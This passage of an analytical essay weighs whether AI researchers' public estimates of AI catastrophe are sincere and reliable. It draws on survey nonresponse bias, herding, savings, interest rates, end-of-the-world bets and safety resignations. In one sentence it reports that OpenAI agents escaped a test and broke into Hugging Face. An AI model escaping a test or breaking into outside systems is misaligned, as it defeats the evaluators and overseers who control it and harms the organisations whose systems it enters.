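| Evan Hubinger | November 2025: alignment is still a hard, unsolved problem | More than 10% within ten years |
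| Samuel Marks | November 2025: thanked by Hubinger for comments on that essay | Possible within a few years, no percentage |
| Neel Nanda | 2022: works on AI safety and considers it important | At least 10%, no date |
| Paul Christiano | March 2023: 10–20% | Expects permanent loss of control if alignment doesn't improve first, no percentage |
| Dario Amodei | 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Calls for the industry to slow down |

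Herding, or moving toward other people's estimates without better evidence, is the least convincing explanation. Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic and adapted it for the public ten months before Coxon's post. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports Hubinger's view that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans. Hubinger's worry clearly predates September, but these statements don't show whether the 10% estimate does. The Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post gives no recording date for Nanda's video, so Nanda may have recorded it before or after Hubinger's post.

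Hubinger and Nanda may not agree. "More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are both minimums, so one of them could believe 12% and the other 60%. Only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline. The shared 10% may just be a convenient threshold for calling a risk unacceptable.

New evidence probably had some effect. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Hubinger said the use of AI to build smarter AI "is happening faster than we thought" (Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*). According to Chivers, Christiano now saw a meaningful risk "in the very near term". This evidence may have affected when people expect a catastrophe more than how likely they think it is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had already given estimates between 10% and 25%, and neither Hubinger's minimum nor Nanda's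 is higher than those.

The simplest explanation is that people said in public what they had long believed. Coxon described colleagues' private fears and claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. Axios reported that dozens of company insiders had sounded increasingly worried for months, which is consistent with both long-held views and new evidence. In a 2025 online discussion about whether safety researchers should say they would prefer everyone to stop, one participant said they would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees said this. The July 2026 petition made a milder request and got more than a thousand signatures in a day.

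Willingness to share an estimate can spread even if the estimates themselves don't. An employee who has for years put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% may keep quiet while colleagues do, then post the number after a respected colleague posts theirs. If many employees did this, the public would see a sudden rise in alarm even though nobody's estimate had changed.

But long-held views aren't necessarily independent. Hubinger and Marks work at the same company and had discussed the same document, and Coxon worked there too. If the average correlation between their errors were 0.5, their three estimates would be worth only one and a half independent ones.

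### Telling copying from justified agreement

Anonymous estimates from before September 8 would settle much of this. The three explanations predict different results for a poll that Anthropic could have given its safety staff in August and again in October.

| Explanation | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Lower, more varied estimates | Estimates closer to the public figures |
| New evidence | Estimates already higher than before July | Little change without further events |
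| Old views made public | Estimates as high as they had been for years | No change |

The 2022 tournament had this kind of design, and few participants changed their minds much. That is evidence against strong herding, at least among people who had to write down their reasons and often didn't know who their teammates were. People might be influenced more by a famous colleague's post than by one from an anonymous teammate.

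A reader of Clarke's essay suggested an experiment that could measure that influence directly, in which effective altruists give a probability, see somebody else's, and then answer again. The other person might be an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field, or a layperson. People who change their answer as much for the layperson as for the expert are giving no weight to expertise. Researchers could also compare the changes with a formula for how far a perfectly rational person would move.

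Even if people respond strongly to experts, researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether that trust is justified. When discussion brings a group's forecasts closer together, its members have learned from each other if the forecasts also get closer to the truth, and have been herding if they don't. The tournament's organizers collected forecasts at each stage, and 38 of the questions now have answers, so researchers can already make this comparison for short-term forecasts.

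## Could the choice to answer a survey produce these patterns?

A survey could give a false picture of who worries about AI because people choose whether to answer it. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues reached in October 2023, 85% didn't answer. If their views on AI differ from those of the 15% who did, the results have nonresponse bias.

The choice to answer can bias the level of an estimate. A survey might find a median of 5%, for example, when the median for all researchers is 2%. It can also bias the link between an estimate and a trait, so that people who have thought more about AI appear more worried than others when they aren't. A survey can have one of these errors without the other.

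### How a link can appear from nowhere

Suppose 4,000 researchers are invited to take a survey. Half are worried about AI, and half have thought a lot about it. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. Those who aren't worried and haven't thought much about AI have a 10% chance of answering. Worry and thought can raise that chance in several ways.

| Answers from each 1,000 people | Either reason doubles the chance, and having both adds nothing | Only both reasons together double the chance | Each reason doubles the chance, so both quadruple it |
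|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, thought a lot | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Worried, thought little | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Not worried, thought a lot | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Not worried, thought little | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share worried, among those who thought a lot | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Share worried, among those who thought little | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Share worried, among all who answer | 57% | 60% | 67% |

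Thinking about AI seems to go with less worry when either reason is enough for someone to answer, and with more worry when it takes both. When the effects multiply, no false link appears, but worry is overstated most, at 67% when the true figure is 50%.

The general rule uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of being worried among people who have thought a lot, divided by the same odds among people who have thought little. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no link. If R is each group's response rate,

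odds ratio among respondents = true odds ratio × [R(both) × R(neither)] / [R(worry only) × R(thought only)].

So a low response rate in one group doesn't by itself create a link. Women were less likely than men to answer the 2023 survey, but this could distort the gap between their estimates only if worry changed women's response rate by a different proportion from men's.

By the same rule, selection could produce the whole link between thought and worry in the 2023 survey. The link has an odds ratio of only about 1.35 after correcting the apparent error in the published table. Selection alone could produce that if worried people who had thought a lot answered at a rate of 19% and everyone else at 14%. AI safety researchers fit the description of the first group well. In the UCL survey, the link between thinking AGI inevitable and worrying most about existential risk or control of AI has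 an odds ratio of about five, and selection could produce it only through a far more unusual pattern of responses.

Selection can also hide real links. In the first column of the table, it halves the odds ratio, so a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1, meaning no link. The equal medians for academic and industry researchers could therefore conceal a real difference.

### What people knew before they answered

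People can decide whether to take part based on their views on AI risk only if they know the survey is about AI risk. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* knew the subject before they came. The Summit's organizers invited leaders in existential safety, so selection began with the invitations.

The AI Impacts invitation, by contrast, didn't mention risk. Grace and colleagues also tested whether money would bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. They offered $50 to 5% of the addresses they had collected and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money answered substantially more often, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that the survey would take a median of 16 minutes. They announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders.

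Recipients could still find clues in the emails, which linked to earlier surveys and included some of the organizers' names and affiliations. In the FAQ that AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025, Grace describes trying different logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as no logo. With each combination, 8–9% of recipients responded before the later reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, but if many people had answered because they supported the institute's cause, its logo should have made a visible difference.

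About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that even if the 5% who left early and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried people in the sample, both medians would still be 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Grace thinks any bias from them is small, since they could see only the first three pages and only the third mentioned extinction. But the bias could be larger. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would drop below 5%. That is hard to believe of all of them, and if 40% would have given at least 5%, the overall share would be 55%.

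### Who answered

To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues compared their random sample of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. For industry workers and women, they compare the group's share of respondents with its share of non-respondents. For highly cited researchers and people in Asia, they compare the group's response rate with the average. Converting all the figures to response rates makes the groups easier to compare.

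| Group | Published comparison | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacted | – | 15% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% |
| Industry workers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% |

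Correcting for these large gaps would barely change the headline estimate. Highly cited researchers gave almost the same answers as everyone else, and industry and academic researchers had the same median. More answers from Asia would, if anything, raise the estimates, because researchers who studied there gave a higher median for extinction.

Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, but there are too few of them in the field to change the total much. If women made up 10% of researchers and 7% of respondents, and no woman in the survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, giving women their proper weight would lower the overall share from 57.8% to about 56%. Women's response rate relative to men's is also uncertain because there were so few women in either sample. The true ratio could be anything from about 43% to slightly over 100%, and at the top of that range women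 were no less likely to respond than men.

The comparison can't include non-respondents' opinions, because nobody can look those up. Respondents could match non-respondents on gender, region, citations and employer and still be more worried about AI.

### How far could the missing answers move the result?

Let q be the share of non-respondents who would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted is then

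0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × q.

The median for the whole population falls below 5% if q, the share of non-respondents who would have given at least 5%, is less than 48.6%. That threshold is only nine points lower than the share among respondents.

That would happen if worried researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to answer as the rest, for example if 17.3% of them answered and 12.7% of the others did. A difference of this size is conceivable, since people outside industry were at least 1.5 times as likely to answer as people in it. But $50 probably means less to someone on an industry salary, whereas the invitation gave people little reason to base their choice to answer on their views about extinction.

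The next table shows the effect of stronger selection. "Worried" means giving an extremely bad outcome at least the probability at the top of the column.

| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with others | Share of all researchers giving at least 5% | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times as likely | 50% | 31% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
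| 3 times | 31% | 17% |
| 5 times | 22% | 11% |

The median among all researchers could therefore easily be 2% or 3%. It could also be higher than reported, since it would reach 10% if more than 52% of non-respondents would have answered 10% or more. With 2,704 answers, the random error in the 57.8% is only about two points either way, but even ten times as many answers with the same bias would give the same wrong median.

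The broader finding, that a substantial minority of AI researchers see a real chance of disaster, is much harder to overturn. For the true share giving at least 5% to be as low as 22%, about 40% of worried researchers would have to have answered the survey, compared with only 8% of the others. Even if every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, the share would be 9%, or about 1,560 published researchers. Without any assumption about non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, and narrowing that range requires an argument about why people didn't answer.

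### Researchers who objected

Some people declined because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and refused to take part. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyze each risk carefully instead of guessing how much to worry.

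If many researchers refused for Dietterich's reasons, and would otherwise have given low estimates, the published median is too high. But we can't infer someone's estimate from their refusal, because they could think the questions badly framed and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

His complaint about framing would apply even if every researcher had answered, because framing affects what respondents say. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment provide a partial check. They didn't ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and their medians were no lower, so that assumption is unlikely to explain the headline result.

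Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it. He objected that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction and were vague about what the AI could do and when. That criticism is fair, but vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates, since the version of the question that named a mechanism, people's inability to control AI, had the highest median.

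Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing. The low response rate among highly cited researchers suggests she was right, but those who did respond gave much the same answers as everyone else. Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues didn't include the main AI ethics conferences. People who publish only at those conferences weren't invited, so a higher response rate wouldn't have included them.

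Müller and Bostrom had the same trouble with an earlier survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer their questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, urging them to reply, and three did. One gave a date for high-level machine intelligence between the median and the mean for their group, and the other two gave earlier dates than both. These three clearly weren't skeptics like Dreyfus, but people who reply to a personal email may have little in common with the 25 who still didn't.

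### Grace's replies

In an FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take the survey. A handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But Grace argues that there are too few of them to matter. Someone who works on AI safety would presumably say that they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. Even if all of these people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and were removed from the results, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median wouldn't change.

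Grace's strongest reply is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject little or very little. People who have discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because the topic matters to them, so committed campaigners probably aren't the source of the 5%.

Still, people can be uneasy about a subject they have barely considered. If people who found AI vaguely worrying were slightly more likely to open an email about its future than people who found the whole topic silly, the estimates would be too high even among respondents who had thought little about AI. Even a mild preference of this kind could reach the 1.37 that moves the median.

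Critics also distrust the survey's funding, some of which comes from organizations linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders. Grace adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce nonresponse bias and then introduce the bias on purpose.

In 2024 Grace included a link in the survey invitation for people to explain why they had declined. Of the tens of thousands who didn't respond, 12 used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. They didn't want to help campaigns to slow AI down, or didn't want long-term risks to draw attention away from "systemic problems". Grace takes this as a hint that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, but thinks even that is unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small.

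The result is more sensitive to this figure than Grace suggests. Suppose that everyone who declines because of their opinions would have given less than 5%, and that other non-respondents think like respondents. If opinions account for 10% of refusals, 53% of all researchers would give at least 5%, and the median would stay at 5%. If opinions account for more than 16%, the median would fall below 5%. Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few replies the true figure could be from 2% to 48%.

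Grace agrees that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A random sample of 200 non-respondents could be enough. If they all answered, the margin of error on their share would be about seven points, small enough to tell 58% from 49%. The hard part would be getting nearly all of them to answer. A cheaper check would compare people who answered at once with those who needed four reminders, since late respondents may resemble people who never reply. If estimates fell with each reminder, they would probably be lower still among the 85% who didn't respond.

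### A survey with a different answer

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL thought that asking for probabilities revealed little about the variety of researchers' views, so they asked an open question about people's greatest worry instead. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers on a preprint website, and offered no payment. Of the 7,595 who started the survey, 5,318 finished. They analyzed 4,260 of the finished surveys, which is 4.3% of the people invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started.

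The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4% of answers. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and disempowerment in 1.0%. Some people who wrote about control may have been thinking of extinction, but the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the result under a title saying its survey suggests AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. The question can't support that conclusion, because it let people name only their greatest worry. Only 10.6% gave even the most common answer, malicious use. The same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't concerned about misinformation (8.8%) or privacy (4.0%).

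The form of the question matters a lot in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which let people express concern about as many scenarios as they liked.

| Worry | Deserves substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts, 2023) | Named as greatest worry (UCL, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of people or public opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |

The wording and samples differ, but researchers can't have stopped caring about all three subjects in nine months. The share for each worry is bound to shrink when people have to choose only one, and here it shrank by a factor of between 10 and 42.

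A median of 5% for extinction is therefore compatible with 3.4% of people naming it first. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and a 95% chance that fake videos will disrupt the next election may well name misinformation. If all 3,718 people answered this way, nobody would name existential risk and the median estimate would still be 5%. The UCL result is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but a 5% median doesn't imply that they are.

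Nonresponse looks like a larger problem in the UCL survey, since 96% of the people invited are missing from the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection, and almost a third of the people who started didn't finish. But even with moderate bias, people whose greatest worry is existential risk would still be a small minority. Their true share would be 6.6% if they were half as likely to answer as others, and 1.7% if they were twice as likely.

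Anyone could use the public AI Impacts data to check directly how often the two attitudes go together, by counting how many of the people who rated the scenarios gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance but thought false information deserved more concern than an AI with the wrong goals.

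## Do people's careers, savings and bets match their stated estimates?

A researcher can write 10% in a survey without believing it and lose nothing, but cancelling a pension or leaving a well-paid job means giving something up. Skeptics therefore often ask why people with high estimates seem to live like everyone else. Comparing people's behaviour with their estimates is only fair for actions that a high estimate ought to change.

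A self-interested person has little reason to try to prevent an AI catastrophe, however likely they think it is. An engineer who quits an AI company gives up a salary and barely lowers their own chance of dying. But a self-interested person who expects a catastrophe has a reason to adapt, for example by spending more now, borrowing, or avoiding investments that take 30 years to pay off. Savings and bets are therefore better evidence of what people believe than careers, which also depend on how much people care about others and how much they think one person can achieve.

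### What should a 10% risk change?

Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years and thinks the danger is the same each year. Let h be the yearly hazard, which is the chance of extinction during a year if humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − h)^10, which must equal 90%, so

h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%.

Americans in their early sixties have about the same chance of dying in a given year from ordinary causes, and few of them stop planning for the future.

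A simple model gives an idea of how much this hazard should change saving. Take a person who will retire in 30 years and must choose what share s of their income to save. Assume that doubling their spending is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. They should then choose the s that maximizes

ln(1 − s) + b × p × ln(s),

where p is the chance that AI doesn't kill them before they retire and b is how much retirement matters to them compared with the present. The answer is s = bp / (1 + bp). If b is 0.176, they would save 15% of their income with no risk from AI.

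| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly hazard | Best saving rate if the danger then ends | Best saving rate if it lasts until retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 2.84% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.70% | 8.1% | 2.2% |

A person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% should save slightly less than their neighbors, but the difference would be too small to notice. Only people with estimates near 50%, or who expect a high risk to last for decades, should have visibly different finances.

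*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes the simpler rule of scaling retirement saving by the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. This can cut saving much further, because it counts AI that makes everyone rich as well as AI that kills them. But someone who expects AI to take their job, or to cause a war they might survive, has a reason to save more.

### Who has stopped saving?

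Some people with high estimates have changed their finances, but the evidence is a few anecdotes. Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts nothing into a 401(k), the usual American retirement account, and doesn't expect the world to last long enough for him to need one.

*No one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay by an effective altruist in London, takes its title from a conversation at a party in 2022. An alignment researcher said that nobody at their workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The report is second-hand, and the writer describes their memory as "so so".

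Several readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. One pointed out that savings matter most if life goes on much as before, and that Americans can often withdraw money from retirement accounts early. Another came to regret every contribution after seeing new AI models from Google and OpenAI.

Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes two more cases. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, avoided a 401(k) because he wanted access to his money in a disaster such as a war fought with AI. This doesn't necessarily mean he was saving less. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon had decided not to save for their children's college and were taking an expensive extra vacation. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, which is a reason to doubt the value of a degree even for someone who thinks extinction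 very unlikely.

Journalists also look for people who have done something unusual, and are unlikely to write about a worried researcher who pays into a pension every month. A collection of their stories therefore can't show how common the unusual behaviour is.

No published survey seems to have asked the same people about their savings and their estimates of AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence is on fear of losing a job to AI. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports on a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads, surveyed in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. In both years, the worried workers were significantly more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings.

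The economists, who had thought worried workers might save more as a precaution, suggest that some were already short of money. Among people who could afford less than a year earlier, those who also feared for their jobs were twice as likely to expect to save less. If a survey found that people with high estimates of catastrophe save less, researchers would have to rule out a similar explanation before concluding that the estimates were the cause.

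### Can interest rates reveal what investors expect?

If most people expected to die soon, or to become very rich, they would all want to save less and borrow more. Lenders would be scarce and could charge higher interest. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay, which they turned into the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It rests on a standard equation,

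r = δ + h + γg.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, not a correlation, δ is impatience, or how strongly people prefer to consume now, and h is the yearly extinction hazard, as before. γ is the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The essay combines δ and h in one term.

With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 1.8%, r is 2.8%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years would raise r to about 3.9%. If people were certain that AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, r would be 31%.

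Chow and colleagues modelled how the prospect of transformative AI would affect interest rates. They assumed that the yearly chance of its arrival is 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They also assumed that when it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance of 30% economic growth. The model predicts a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to the rate, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%.

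They concluded that investors either didn't expect transformative AI soon or had made an enormous mistake. If 30-year rates should have been three percentage points higher, the Treasury bond market alone was mispriced by about $1 trillion.

But interest rates are a poor test of beliefs about extinction. In the model, raising the chance that AI kills everyone on arrival from 0 to 100% only moves the predicted rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. Both outcomes weaken the reason to save, because an extra dollar of savings is useless to someone who has died and almost useless to someone who is 190 times richer after 20 years of 30% growth. The rate therefore depends much more on when investors expect transformative AI than on whether they expect to survive it.

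The effect of a moderate estimate on interest rates would also be hard to see. A 10% risk over ten years adds about one percentage point, but the 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

### Objections and later evidence

One reader of the essay objected that prices can only reflect what traders think about, and that hardly any of them think about the probability of transformative AI. Others replied that the chance to make so much money would tempt somebody to start. But someone at a trading firm may not be able to act on the idea. According to another reader, nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, uses the firm's money for interest rate bets that could take years to pay off.

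Extinction is also difficult to trade on. An investor who expects rates to rise can short government bonds, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Paul Christiano has written about holding such a position in 30-year bonds. The trade makes money only if other investors change their minds before an extinction. Chow and colleagues accept this but note that someone who borrows money and spends it doesn't depend on others changing their minds.

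The equation leaves out saving for protection. People who fear a disaster they might live through, such as a war or a collapse in wages, want to save more, which lowers interest rates. Fear of a severe AI catastrophe short of extinction could therefore cancel out the effect of fear of extinction on rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) tests how bond investors respond to AI progress by examining American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier in response to a release.

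Investors who became more afraid of extinction after each release should have pushed yields up. Under the equation, the average fall in yields could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points.

The second reading is hard to believe if taken literally. If the effects of all 30 releases had lasted, investors would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 2.9 percentage points in total. Their estimate would have had to start at 2.9% or more a year, or at least roughly 26% over ten years, and then fall as AI improved.

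Economists have offered other explanations for the fall in yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether lower yields are bad news about growth. The research suggests that AI progress could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. The type of model may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of proprietary models and rise around the release of models that anyone can download.

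Whether AI is predicted to raise or lower interest rates depends on the model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that richer households will control more of the future AI workforce, and found that expecting such AI could push one-year interest rates to 10–16%. In Maresca's 2026 model, where wealth and risk differ across households, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

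In a paper on long-run interest rates, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite Chow and colleagues' argument and note that Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect those rates. Until economists agree on whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers rates, low rates are weak evidence that investors dismiss it, and even weaker evidence that they dismiss the risk of extinction.

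### Betting on the end of the world

Two people who disagree about extinction can't settle it with an ordinary bet, because if the worried person is right, nobody is left to pay or collect. Instead, the optimist can pay first. The worried person can then spend the money right away, and pays back a larger sum if extinction doesn't happen.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. The outcome should be easy to judge, because the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* say that Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. If either man dies first, his heirs may inherit his side of the bet.

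Let p be Yudkowsky's probability that AI ends the world by then, and i the real interest rate he could earn on the $100. He breaks even when the $100 with 13 years of interest equals the amount he expects to repay:

100 × (1 + i)^13 = 200 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + i)^13 / 2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of the end of the world by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
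| 5.5% | about 0% |

At 2% interest, a self-interested person should take Yudkowsky's side of the bet only if they think AI has more than a 35% chance of ending the world by 2030. At 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years, so the bet is no better or worse than a loan. Caplan noticed this and called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

Caplan has remarked that for years none of Yudkowsky's many followers tried to make the same bet. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because a person who puts the risk at 10% by 2030 would expect to lose money on these terms. At 2% interest, $100 in savings would grow to $129 over the 13 years, and this person could afford to promise at most $144 in return for the $100. The $15 difference is hardly enough to justify the trouble of finding an opponent.

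The second person to accept was Greg Colbourn, who took $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030, as Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn's bet began later than Yudkowsky's, which left less time to earn interest, so the break-even probability at 2% interest was higher, between 35% and 50%. Colbourn also made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and Colbourn will owe twice that, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive at the end of 2027.

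People with the same estimate of extinction can make opposite decisions about any of these bets because they have different access to credit. Somebody who can borrow cheaply from a bank has no reason to accept worse terms from an economist, even if they are sure the world will end. Somebody who can borrow only on a credit card at 15% might accept Caplan's terms without worrying about AI at all, because they amount to a loan at 5.5% a year. One participant in the discussion of the €10,000 bet could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, and feared that the rate would rise.

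The optimist must also trust the pessimist to repay. Someone who expects the world to end has reason to spend the money, and may have none left to repay if it doesn't. Requiring security would defeat the purpose. One critic of the €10,000 bet argued that someone who must lock up twice the sum they receive would do better to give their own money directly to PauseAI.

The bets are often too small to show much about what people believe, and the bettors may have other motives. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked that the announcement of theirs say he hoped to use Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. The joke and the publicity may have been worth more than the $100.

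A bet on the economy avoids the problem of payment, since both sides may well be alive to settle it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on whether world output will change to an unprecedented degree within 20 years. Karnofsky expects that it will, and believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Taking his side is therefore good evidence that someone expects AI to transform the world, but weak evidence that they expect people to die.

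### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 prompted colleagues to publish their own estimates. It also cost him money. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.

Fear of dying can't explain the timing. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over ten years should put it at about 0.2% over the next two months, and even someone who says 90% should put it below 4%. A selfish person with either estimate would have waited for the shares. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, so giving up the shares made his warning more believable. His decision is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

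His reasons also went beyond the size of the risk. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. A colleague could agree with him about the danger but disagree that Anthropic would cut corners.

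Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, notes high-profile resignations over safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI before Coxon's. Mills adds that several researchers, particularly at Google, had left for similar reasons, but after years of work and presumably after receiving their shares. Nobody seems to have counted these departures or compared the estimates of people who left with those of people who stayed.

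Joshua Clymer left Columbia University during his degree to work at the Center for AI Safety, and told Marketplace in 2023 that he didn't expect to go back. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe, but that may not have been his only reason for leaving, because he also thought AI would replace most jobs within 20 years and make the diploma pointless.

Most worried employees stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though he shares Coxon's fears. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building. Thompson finds it dizzying that the industry's leaders write as if they want someone to stop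 them, including in the July 2026 petition, and then go back to work on more powerful systems.

Whether this is inconsistent depends on what a person thinks would happen if they left. Suppose two safety researchers would both answer 10% in a survey about the chance of extinction. One believes their work lowers the chance from 10% to 9.999%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, which is a strong reason to stay. The other believes their work speeds up the AI race and raises the chance by the same amount, so they have an equally strong reason to leave.

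Employees who see Anthropic as the more careful developer can also argue that if it slowed down alone, it would only help less careful developers. They may be right, but the argument is convenient for people with valuable shares. Coxon, who had heard it as an insider, said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify continuing.

### Are the estimates insincere?

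For most of these people, it is doubtful that their behavior conflicts with their stated estimates. Someone who says 10%, or even 25%, should save slightly less, should refuse Caplan's bet, and could reasonably either stay at an AI company or leave it. Someone who gave the same estimate insincerely would behave in much the same way, so these choices are weak evidence of whether people mean what they say.

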